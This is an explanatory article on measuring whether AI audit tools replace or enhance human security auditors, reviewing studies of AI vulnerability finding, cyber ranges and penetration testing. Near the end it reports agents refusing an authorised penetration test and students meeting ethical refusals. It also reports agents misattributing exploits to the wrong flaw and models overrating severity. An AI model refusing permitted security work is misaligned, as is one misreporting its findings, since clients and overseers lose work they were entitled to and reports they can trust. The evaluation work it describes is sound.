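# AI tools in expert security audits: whether they replace or enhance the auditor, and how to check their judgement

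## What a security audit produces, and what replacing or enhancing the auditor means

In a security audit, specialists examine software or a computer system for flaws that an attacker could use, then write a report listing their findings. A finding is a claim that a particular flaw exists at a particular place, usually with evidence, a severity rating and a suggested repair. Clients also infer that the auditors competently examined the parts of the code without findings, though auditors seldom put this in writing. A company that releases a product based on an audit relies on both the findings and this inference.

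Auditors now share this work with AI systems built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants. These systems search code for flaws, rate them and write them up. Whether they replace the auditor or make the auditor better depends on the part of the audit.

### The tasks in an audit

The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides a security assessment into planning, execution and post-execution. In a source code audit, these phases cover seven tasks: agreeing the scope, building the threat model, searching, validating, rating severity, reporting and checking the fix.

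The auditor and client agree on the scope of the audit, which covers the code to be examined, how long the audit lasts and which tests the client allows. The threat model describes what an attacker could want from the system, where untrusted data enters it, and what each kind of user may do. For example, in Outline, a web application in which teams write documents together, a user who may edit a document should not be able to decide who else administers it. That rule is a security boundary, though nothing in the programming language marks it as one.

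GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes how researchers at the code-hosting company ran an AI audit tool on Outline. The tool found a function that added a group of users to a document after checking only whether the person calling it could edit the document. An editor could therefore add a group they belonged to, give it administrator rights, and so become an administrator. The finding was still a candidate, meaning that nobody had checked it. The researchers validated it by reading the source and carrying out the attack on a test copy, where it worked as described.

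Rating severity means judging how much harm the flaw allows and what access an attacker needs beforehand (here, an account and the right to edit one document). The report then goes to the maintainers, the people responsible for the project. Outline's maintainers fixed the flaw within three days. Someone still has to repeat the attack on the repaired version and look for the same mistake in nearby code. In Outline, the function for removing a group had the same weak check.

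Auditors triage large batches of candidate findings by sorting them into real, false, duplicate and out of scope, and ranking the real ones. Triage can greatly reduce the number of findings. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft started with thousands of raw AI findings and ended with 99 checked reports for six projects.

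A penetration test has a narrower aim than an audit. The testers attack a running system as an intruder would, and they succeed if they find one way in. A tool that breaks into a network once has therefore done what a penetration tester does, but an auditor would still have to look for other ways in. NIST lists penetration testing among the techniques for validating vulnerabilities, along with password cracking and social engineering (tricking staff), and advises organisations to combine techniques because none gives a complete picture alone. A bug bounty is a software owner's standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting valid vulnerabilities. Bounty hunters pick their own targets, and none of them commits to covering all the code.

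### Bug, vulnerability and false positive

The same few lines of code can be harmless or disastrous. These come, slightly simplified, from the chat server Rocket.Chat, where GitHub's tool found them:

```
const valid = validatePassword(password, storedHash);
if (!valid) {
    return false;   // refuse the login
}
```

The function `validatePassword` returns a Promise, an object that will later hold the true or false result. JavaScript treats any object in a condition as true, so `!valid` is always false and the rejection code never runs. Adding `await` before the call fixes this by making the program wait for the result.

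The missing word is a bug because the program does not do what its programmer intended. It is also a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker cross a boundary the software should defend. When Rocket.Chat runs as a set of separate services, its login code is open to the network. GitHub's researchers signed in with an arbitrary password and read messages from a channel.

If the same mistake were in a function that only decides whether to show users a reminder about their own password, it would be a bug but not a vulnerability, because an attacker would gain nothing from it. Or suppose that a second component checked the password again before opening a session. A tool that had read only the lines above would report a login bypass, but the attack would fail. That report would be a false positive, a claimed vulnerability that does not exist. GitHub's researchers found real cases where the model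 overlooked one of several layers of authentication.

Whether a behavior is a vulnerability depends as much on the program's intended use as on its code. If a program is meant to run its user's scripts, letting that user inject a command gives them no new abilities. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, says a function that executes commands is a vulnerability only if executing them is an unintended side effect, and that the vulnerability is exploitable only if untrusted data can reach the function. An auditor can't judge either condition without a threat model.

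### How an AI audit tool works

An AI audit tool of 2026 consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model tasks and access to the code and other software, and stores its output. In GitHub's open-source version, the model first divides a repository into components and records what each is for, where untrusted input enters and what an ordinary user may do. It then suggests likely kinds of flaw in each component, under instructions not to investigate them yet.

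A fresh session of the model, with none of the earlier exchange in its context, treats each suggestion as unproven. It has to trace the flaw through the source code, give the file and line, and describe a realistic attack and what the attacker would gain. The instructions explicitly allow it to report that it found nothing. GitHub's researchers divided the work this way because models tend to skip steps in long tasks, and because asking for any flaw anywhere produces many invented ones. The right size for each task varies by model, and Stöckli told Help Net Security that too many instructions can now hold a model back.

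The first stage produced 1,003 suggestions across more than 40 repositories, mostly web applications, and the second kept 139. Merging duplicates left 91, which the researchers inspected by hand. They could not reproduce 20, set aside 52 as too minor, and judged 19 worth reporting.

Commercial tools follow a similar order but rely more on running code. OpenAI's Codex Security starts by building a threat model that the customer can edit, according to *Codex Security now in research preview*. It then tries to confirm each suspected flaw in an isolated environment. It can extract a small piece of code and run it on many generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing, or use a mathematical solver to answer a question about numeric limits. The best outcome is a proof of concept, an input or program that demonstrates the flaw when run.

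Older automatic tools apply fixed rules. Static analysis, also called static application security testing (SAST), examines code without running it. The analyser marks the places where untrusted data enters (sources) and the operations that such data could make dangerous (sinks), then flags any path from a source to a sink that lacks a cleaning step. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes a limit of this method. In its example, a web application receives an address to which it should send the user's browser, checks it against a list of permitted patterns, decodes it, and redirects. The analyser can detect the check but usually cannot determine whether it still holds after decoding changes the text, which decides whether an attacker can send users elsewhere. Static analysis would also miss Outline's flaw, because no dangerous data reaches a dangerous operation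 and only the required permission is wrong.

OpenAI sells an alternative to static analysis, so its account of the method deserves some caution, but it acknowledges that rule-based tools are excellent at catching known patterns at scale, with predictable trade-offs. Models are less predictable. GitHub warns that a second run on the same code can give entirely different results, and recommends several runs, perhaps with different models. Its researchers also suspect that their tool is poor at finding memory errors, although most of the code they tested was in languages that prevent such errors.

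The two methods also work together. GitHub uses a model to triage alerts from CodeQL, its rule-based analyser. OpenAI chose not to start from such alerts, partly because they would draw the model towards places where another tool had already looked. Another reason, which matters for any evaluation, was that it is hard to tell which discoveries are the model's own once it starts from someone else's findings.

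### What the strongest models can do

The best official measurement of attacking skill is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both of these OpenAI models took over a well-defended simulated company network, with no deliberately planted way in, in every run they completed; the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The conditions favoured the models, however, because their safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a router misconfiguration gave them a better start than AISI had intended. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run, with access to source code, that validated 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, each of which lets an ordinary user take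 full control of the machine, for $1.2 million in computing charges. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of vulnerabilities models find on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning effort and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). None of these figures compares a model with an auditor on the same code.

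### Substitution, enhancement and assistance gain

Substitution means that the tool does a task to the required standard without the expert, and that the expert would add nothing. Enhancement means that the expert and the tool together do the task better than either does alone. Assistance gain is how much better the expert does with the tool than without it, however well the tool does alone.

An assistance gain does not establish enhancement, because the auditor and tool together may still do worse than the tool alone. A junior auditor might find twice as many vulnerabilities with a tool as without it, but fewer than the tool finds alone, because the auditor keeps dismissing real findings as false. A firm that compared only the auditor's results with and without the tool would miss this, so the numerical test also needs the results of the tool working alone.

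A firm that lets software do all the searching has not shown that the software can replace its experts. It may have chosen software because searching by hand costs too much, and its experts might still have found things the software missed.

OpenAI's Linux run shows how unevenly the work can be divided. The table is based on Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

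| Task | Software's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | None described | Researchers choose the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system |
| Threat model | Agents pick out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the whole | None described |
| Search | Agents produce 2,308 candidates in 12 hours | None described |
| Validation | Agents reproduce 1,724 candidates and build working attacks | Researchers review every attack |
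| Severity | Not specified | Researchers review every proposed rating |
| Report and fix | Agents write the patches | Researchers review every patch before it goes to the maintainers |

The agents searched without people here, and nobody could have read thousands of candidates by hand. Whether the agents replaced auditors in the search depends on what they missed, which the number of candidates doesn't show. People did help with validation. In an early run the agents claimed 200 successful attacks, and human reviewers found that 20 of them had gained full control through a different flaw from the one assigned. Those 20 attacks worked, but the findings were wrong because a finding is a claim about one particular flaw. OpenAI then added an independent check for this error and kept the human review.

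A model can also be more reliable at identifying real flaws than at rating their severity. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on its programme for securing widely used software, gives results for 1,752 findings that its model Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. The model had therefore found nearly 500 real flaws but overrated their severity. A client who asked only whether the tool works would get a different answer depending on which task the tester had scored.

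The required standard also depends on the software's risk. In *AI as a Force Multiplier for Security Engineers*, written for the blockchain audit firm Sigma Prime, Baird accepts that an AI-only review may be good enough for lower-risk software but rejects it for blockchain systems, where one missed flaw can cause an immediate and irreversible loss of funds. The same search tool, with the same misses, could therefore count as a replacement for the auditor on lower-risk software but not on blockchain systems.

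## How to test whether a tool replaces or enhances experts

The test needs three scores on the same targets: the expert alone (H), the tool alone (A), and the expert working with the tool (HA). The definitions then become comparisons between numbers:

- Assistance gain is HA − H.
- The pair shows enhancement if HA is higher than both H and A.
- The tool substitutes for the expert if A is non-inferior to H and HA is no better than A.

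A is non-inferior to H if the data rule out A falling below H by more than a margin the testers fixed in advance. Terms vary between authors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, calls an assistance gain "augmentation" and enhancement "synergy". Much of the literature on AI risk calls an assistance gain "uplift".

Each of the three conditions, or arms, needs a strict definition. An expert "alone" still has a debugger, a search engine and perhaps a static analyser. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies, and one pointed out that any control group has some technology available, so a measured gain is always relative to that technology. For an audit, the sensible expert-alone arm (H) is the firm's normal practice without the AI tool.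 In the tool-alone arm (A), nobody may pick out the good findings before scoring, because that would add human judgement and make it an expert-with-tool arm (HA). The HA arm should get as many expert hours as the H arm, including the time spent reading the tool's output.

### A worked example with 100 known flaws

Suppose the test programs contain 100 known flaws, which the testers may have planted. Experts alone find 55, and the tool alone finds 62. If the experts find 70 with the tool's help, the assistance gain is 15. This counts as enhancement because 70 is also more than the tool found alone.

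Now suppose that they find only 61. The assistance gain is still 6, so a study without an A arm would support giving the experts the tool. But the firm would have found one more flaw by running the tool alone, so the experts added nothing to it.

Both patterns occur in practice. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues describes experiments that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it.

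A total can also hide differences between types of flaw. Suppose 20 of the 100 are business-logic flaws, where the code runs as written but lets someone break the rules the software is meant to enforce, as in Outline's faulty permission check.

| | Business-logic flaws (20) | Other flaws (80) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone (H) | 12 | 43 | 55 |
| Tool alone (A) | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| Found by both, working separately | 2 | 38 | 40 |

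The tool leads overall but misses 18 of the 20 business-logic flaws, so it can't replace the experts there. The pair's total of 61 might consist of 10 business-logic flaws and 51 others. In that case, the experts added eight business-logic flaws but lost nine others by dismissing real findings. The firm should then keep its experts on business logic and have them overrule the tool less often elsewhere, even though the totals alone suggest that it doesn't need the experts.

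In the table, the experts and the tool, working separately, found 77 different flaws between them (55 + 62 − 40). If the experts and the tool find 70 when working together, that shows enhancement, but merging the results of two separate searches would still find more, provided that whoever checks the merged list doesn't throw out real findings. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and their average benefit was too uncertain to tell from zero. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer review limited to generative AI, found better results where people and AI divided the work, but it calls that analysis exploratory and warns that it doesn't establish cause.

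Testers should name the types of flaw before they see any results, because with enough types, some will show a large gap by luck. Comparing types also takes more data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, puts the sample needed to show that an effect differs between groups at about four times the sample for the overall effect. A very large gap can be detected with a smaller sample. In the example, the experts found ten business-logic flaws that the tool missed, and the tool found none that they missed. If both were equally good at finding these flaws, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 500 tests.

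### Testing for non-inferiority

Most statistical tests are designed to detect a difference between two scores. A non-significant result doesn't show that the tool is as good as the expert, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

Suppose a test has only 20 flaws, and the experts find 11 while the tool finds 8, with five found by both. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rate, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from 44 percentage points worse for the tool to 14 points better. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the tool could still be far worse than the experts.

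*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a similar problem in a biology trial, which had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. Its estimates ruled out only gains above 2.6 times, so AI help could have doubled the novices' performance without the study detecting it.

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the tool is worse than the expert by at least the margin, and the tool passes only if the data rule this out. In the example with 100 flaws, the experts found 15 that the tool missed, and the tool found 22 that the experts missed. The tool leads by 7, and the standard error of that lead (the typical size of its chance variation) is √(15 + 22 − 7²/100), or about 6. The lowest plausible value of the lead is 7 − 1.645 × 6, or about −3, where 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound. The tool is non-inferior if the testers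 had fixed a margin of 5 flaws, but with a margin of 2 the result doesn't establish non-inferiority, and a larger test would be needed to decide.

This calculation treats the flaws as the sample and the experts as fixed, so it applies only to that team. A study needs many auditors to support conclusions about auditors in general. It also needs several runs of the tool, because the output varies between runs.

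The second half of the substitution test, that HA is no better than A, needs the same treatment, because a small study can easily miss a real contribution from the experts. The testers should first set the largest contribution they would be willing to lose, then show that HA − A is smaller than that.

### Choosing the margin

The margin is the amount of lost performance that the client would accept in exchange for doing without the expert, and statistics can't supply it. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people at working out what a compiled program does, using a margin of one point on a seven-point scale. The paper's reasoning was that one point was a single item, and even strong analysts sometimes missed one. On one task, the group of leading commercial models averaged 0.43 points below the best people, with a lower bound of −0.92, and passed.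 On the other, the group averaged 1.50 points below, with a lower bound of −2.21, and failed.

A margin of one point in seven is about 14%, which in an audit would let a tool pass while finding 14 fewer flaws out of every 100, any of which could empty a client's accounts. An audit firm should therefore base its margin on the harm a missed flaw could do, with a narrower margin for critical flaws than for minor ones. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many flaws to test with.

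Doria and colleagues used the customary 5% significance threshold, while *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI. The group result that passed had a p-value of 0.029, so it would have failed at the stricter threshold. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends that researchers state in the abstract whether a study tests for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, and register the scoring criteria before collecting data. Otherwise, a vendor could see the results and then choose a margin that its product meets.

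After trial runs with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommended that studies of this kind describe how AI helps or hinders people rather than test hypotheses, partly because regulators did not yet face a yes-or-no decision that depended on the answer. A firm deciding whether to stop paying for expert review does face such a decision, but it would still benefit from recording its auditors at work. The recordings could show, for instance, that auditors dismissed real findings because the tool's explanations were poor.

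### Crossover or separate groups

Auditors differ greatly in skill. If one group works with the tool and another without it, chance differences in skill between the groups can outweigh the tool's effect. A crossover design avoids this by having each auditor work with the tool on some targets and without it on others.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a crossover study of people repairing vulnerabilities. One group repairs the first and third programs by hand and the second and fourth with an AI assistant, and the other group does the reverse. Every program is therefore repaired both ways, and each participant's work with the AI can be compared with their own work by hand. Each scored program needs a different kind of repair, so that participants can't learn a fix from the AI and reuse it by hand. Participants have 30 minutes for each repair, and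 the researchers calculate that they need 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect.

The weakness of a crossover is that using a tool can change how people work afterwards, with or without it. Biolo and colleagues expect the balanced order to cancel this out, but *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) gives reasons for doubt. It shows that randomly switching help on and off between decisions biases estimates when people gradually come to trust the tool too much, start ignoring its alerts, or learn when to rely on it. In the repair study, every participant uses the AI on a practice task before the scored repairs begin, so the AI may have influenced even the manual results. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

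Testing an auditor at several stages separates effects that a single average would mix together. Suppose an auditor finds 55 flaws without the tool, 52 on first using it, and 66 after a month of daily use. The immediate effect is −3, the habituation effect (the change that comes with practice) is +14, and the total is +11. A one-day study would make the tool look harmful. If the auditor then loses access to the tool and finds 50, the skilling effect is −5, meaning that the auditor's unaided work has got worse.

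Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all of these by giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no access, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. Their mathematics covers single yes-or-no decisions and a tool that doesn't change, so it doesn't carry over directly to a week-long audit with a chatbot, though they argue that the same concepts apply. An audit firm with a dozen staff can't fill that many groups, but it can at least let its auditors practise on code outside the test until their results level off, and have each auditor do all the unaided work before first using the tool. Different auditors would then need to take the targets in different orders, so that the harder code isn't all audited with the tool or all without it.

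### Who counts as an expert

Experts are expensive, so researchers often recruit cheaper participants. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students to study AI in legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. Biolo and colleagues used eight PhD students in their pilot and plan to recruit freelance developers. Freelancers suit their question, which is about programmers without security training, but the results won't support conclusions about auditors.

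Testing a tool with novices can reverse the conclusion, because the result depends on whether the person or the AI performs better alone. In the 2024 review, when people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. A tool that finds 62 flaws will appear to replace students who find 30, and working with them will probably make its results worse. The same tool might enhance auditors who find 75.

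Skill with AI varies too, and an excellent auditor who has never used a language model may get little from one. The guidelines recommend measuring skill in both security and AI beforehand and balancing the groups on each. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that human baselines in AI evaluations need more rigour and transparency, and offer a checklist for reporting them. A report on an audit study should at least give the auditors' years of experience and familiarity with the programming language, and explain how the researchers chose them.

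### Time and false alarms

A tool could find every flaw by reporting every line, so the study should report false alarms and expert hours for each arm as well as real flaws. Suppose the tool in the example submitted 400 reports to find its 62 flaws, while the experts submitted 60 to find their 55. At half an hour each, dismissing the tool's 338 false reports would take 169 hours. If an expert has to do that, the tool has given experts more validation work, even though it may have replaced them in searching.

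The same graders should score all three arms by the same rules, without knowing which arm each report came from. A model's prose is often easy to recognise, so the reports need some preparation first. The guidelines suggest removing identifying details and shuffling the reports. The score also has to measure what matters. Biolo and colleagues, for example, run hidden security tests on each repair because a patch can pass all the tests its author can see and still leave the vulnerability in place.

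The time a tool saves is hard to measure. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has run two studies in which experienced open-source developers did randomly chosen tasks with or without AI. In the first, which used tools from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, and developers' own estimates of their speed-up could be quite unreliable. A survey in which auditors say that a tool saves them a day a week is therefore weak evidence that it does.

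In the second study, which began in August 2025, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. The study was therefore missing the tasks most likely to benefit from AI. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more, and METR considers the estimate unreliable and thinks it probably understates the time saved. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took. An audit study can prevent some of these problems by assigning the targets and recording the auditors' screens, although auditors who dislike working without AI may still refuse to take part.

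### Missing arms and outdated models

The most common fault is leaving out a score for the AI alone, and it is also the easiest to correct. *AutoAnalysis* collected 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers, and only 171 of them came with that score. Across all the effects, people with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. Among those 171, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for that review, and its authors checked only small samples, but the 2024 review found the same pattern in an almost entirely separate set of experiments. Results varied so widely between experiments that neither average can predict the result in a particular audit firm.

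The repair study by Biolo and colleagues also lacks an A arm, so it can't show whether the developers will contribute anything beyond what the AI would do alone. Doria and colleagues compared agents with people but did not test the two together, so an agent that passes might still do better with an analyst's help.

Models also change faster than researchers can publish. A provider can update a model mid-study without announcing it. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, and could no longer access the earlier version. Pinning the exact version, where the provider allows it, keeps a study consistent, but the results can still become outdated. Biolo and colleagues ran their 2026 pilot with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the systems that auditors now use.

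A full study is slow to repeat because it needs new participants each time. The A arm needs none, so a firm that has kept its targets private can run each new model on them within days and compare the result with its existing H score. Measuring what experts add to the new model still requires a new HA arm. Even if the new model alone finds 80 flaws where experts using the old model found 70, experts using the new model might still find more than 80.

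## What comparisons of experts, AI tools and the two together have found

None of the security studies described here tested professionals alone, a tool alone, and the professionals with the tool on the same targets. Two studies of reverse engineering come closest, because they used the same two programs. In one, people worked on the programs with and without an AI assistant, and in the other, newer models worked on them alone.

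### Experts and novices with an assistant

When a supplier hands over only a compiled program, auditors need to reverse engineer it, which means working out what it does without the source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 self-described experts, who averaged six years' experience, and 24 self-described novices, who averaged two.

The researchers wrote two programs of fewer than 500 lines each. RPC is a server that takes commands over its own encrypted protocol, and Secrets is a store for encrypted files. Participants had to explain how an attacker could read a protected file. In Secrets, the command for displaying a file doesn't confine users to their own folder, so an attacker can read the hash of the administrator's key. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that should not reveal the key itself, but this key depends on only two bytes. The attacker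 can try the 65,536 possibilities until one gives the right hash, and then decrypt the file.

Each participant analysed one program with the assistant and the other without it, assigned at random. They worked in a decompiler, which turns compiled code into something resembling source code, and could not run the programs. The assistant could summarise a function, suggest names for functions and variables, or look for vulnerabilities. It used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Two researchers marked the written explanations from 0 to 8, and the team divided each mark by the minutes spent to get a rate of understanding.

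With the assistant, the novices' rate rose from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute (98% before rounding). The experts averaged about 0.08, and the assistant made no significant difference to their rate.

The 98% reflects speed as much as understanding. A novice who explains half as much in a quarter of the time doubles their rate but misses half of what they would otherwise have explained. Basque and colleagues also found no significant difference between the rates of assisted novices and experts, and concluded that the novices had reached expert level, but only a non-inferiority test could show that.

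The experts' average gain was small, but the time they spent on some functions changed much more. With the assistant, they spent much less time on four functions that implement standard algorithms, such as Base64 encoding, but at least three times as long on two functions written specially for these programs. The model itself chose a correct name for 85% of the standard functions, against 66% for people. (The paper describes this difference as significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, which may be a misprint.) For all the other functions, the model got 57% right and people 65%, a difference that was not significant.

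In the most worrying result for auditors, three participants reported a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in RPC that did not exist. The assistant's vulnerability search had suggested the flaw, and all three had spent more than twice the average time on the functions concerned. Participants who used the search more also scored lower overall, but this doesn't show that it hurt them, since people who were already stuck may have been more likely to try it. Misunderstandings appeared in 10 of the 48 assisted explanations and 10 of the 48 unassisted ones, but only assisted participants described things that did not exist.

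The best performers asked the assistant for a first impression and then did the rest themselves. Nine of the ten people with the highest rates when using the assistant asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it. They averaged 1.7 questions per function, while the ten slowest averaged 3.4. Good analysts may need fewer answers, so copying their habits won't necessarily help others.

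### Newer models on the same programs

Doria and colleagues ran nine models on RPC and Secrets, five times each. The models used the same decompiler as Basque and colleagues' human participants and, like them, could not run the programs. The marking scheme had seven points, leaving out the eighth that the participants could earn for a fully correct solution. For each program, the researchers compared the models with the ten participants who had the highest rates of understanding. The table gives average scores for some of the models.

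| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were each non-inferior to the ten best people on both programs, with a margin of one point. They were faster, averaging about 11 minutes on each program, while the best people averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. As a group, the leading commercial models failed the non-inferiority test on RPC, but only because the group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is older than the other two. The individual results are more useful than the group average to a firm, because it buys a particular model.

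A study of a tool working alone measures the model and the software around it together, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model is weak. Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on RPC when it had to request the code piece by piece. When the researchers put the whole decompiled program in its prompt, it scored 6.8 and passed the non-inferiority test.

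The human scores also call for caution. The ranking for each program included all 48 people, each of whom had used the assistant on one of the two programs. The top ten therefore probably include some people who had AI help, in which case their average would mix the expert-alone and expert-with-tool conditions. They may also include novices, who made up half of the ten fastest assisted participants in the original study. Because the researchers ranked people by rate, a slow analyst with full marks could have missed the top ten.

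The models may also have had an unfair advantage. The programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, so Doria and colleagues could not rule out that the training data included them.

### Whether this amounts to substitution

On these two programs, three models meet the first condition for substitution, that the tool does no worse than the expert, subject to the doubts about the human scores. Nobody has tested the second condition, that an expert adds nothing to the tool, but it might hold, because in the older study experts with an assistant did about as well as experts without one. The new models match the best people, and if the same pattern held for them, an expert would add little to GPT-5.5 Pro on a program of this size.

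But the experts in the older study worked with GPT-4o and similar models, and nobody has tested experts working with GPT-5.5 Pro on these programs. An expert might add points the model misses, or might lead it to change correct answers to wrong ones.

These programs would also be poor targets for that experiment. GPT-5.5 Pro already averages 6.8 out of 7 on RPC, so an expert could add at most 0.2 points there, and at most one point on Secrets. With so little room for improvement, the pair would almost certainly look "no better than the tool", however good the expert was. Measuring what experts contribute requires a program that the model only partly explains.

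The models might also do less well on larger programs. The strongest models fetched code from all over RPC and seldom returned to it. Only 8% of their function views were repeats, compared with 86% for the best people. This approach works when the whole program fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Doria and colleagues checked whether the decompiled code of 4,000 real programs would fit in a window of a million tokens (short pieces of text). It was too long for the window in 1.9% of the Linux system programs and 39.1% of the Windows applications. A model could still read a large program selectively, but neither study tested how well it would do this.

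A more basic difference between a puzzle and an audit is that participants knew a route to the protected file existed and could stop once they had found it. An auditor doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find, and has to keep looking after finding one.

### Professionals and agents on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic comparison, on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. They gave the same job to several AI agents, including two versions of ARTEMIS, which they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other models, and a separate module checks each finding before submission.

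The researchers scored each valid finding for severity and technical difficulty. They gave eight severity points for a critical vulnerability, five for a high-severity one and two for a minor one. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost some difficulty points. The table shows two of the ten professionals and four of the agents.

| | Reports submitted | Share valid | Severity points | Total score |
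|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 95.2 |
| Fourth-placed entrant | 13 | 100% | 64 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. This result doesn't depend much on the scoring. ARTEMIS would still have come second on severity alone, behind the professional who finished fourth overall. It would have come third on the number of valid findings, with 9, behind two professionals with 13 each.

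ARTEMIS did better than most of the individual professionals, but that doesn't mean it could replace the group. Together, the ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which were found by only one or two people. Even the most productive individuals found only about a quarter of the total. A client who needs broad coverage benefits from hiring people who look in different places, so the useful comparison is between adding ARTEMIS to a team and adding another person. Lin and colleagues didn't test professionals working with an agent, so their results can't show which is better.

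ARTEMIS also submitted more false reports. Eight of the ten professionals submitted none, while two in 11 reports from the better version of ARTEMIS were false, as were five in 11 from the GPT-5 version. Somebody at the university had to examine each false report. Some configurations of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, against $60 for a professional, but that comparison leaves out the time spent checking reports and the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them if they endangered the network.

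The three GPT-5 agents in the table scored between 19 and 53 points, which again shows how much the score depends on the software around the model. Claude Code and another agent refused the task, but the same underlying models did it when run through ARTEMIS. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably place higher.

### Agents against assisted students

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people who had an AI assistant, whereas the people in the university network study worked without agents. The researchers followed 41 of the 95 competitors, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour hacking competition at another university, and recorded 2,299 messages to the assistant. They also ran 12 combinations of agent software and model on the competition's 17 puzzles. The puzzles were new,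 so neither the students nor the models could have seen the solutions.

The best combination scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points and would have finished second. It cost $96 and took about a fifth of the running time. But it was the best of 12, and a firm choosing an agent in advance might not have picked it.

Tang and colleagues found that students' vague requests and missing context limited the assistant's success more than its reasoning did. The agents avoided this problem because they chose their own prompts and ran their own tools. Students complained about flawed reasoning and refusals on ethical grounds, but the researchers suspect that many didn't understand why the assistant had failed. They suspect this partly because the agents didn't have the same difficulties.

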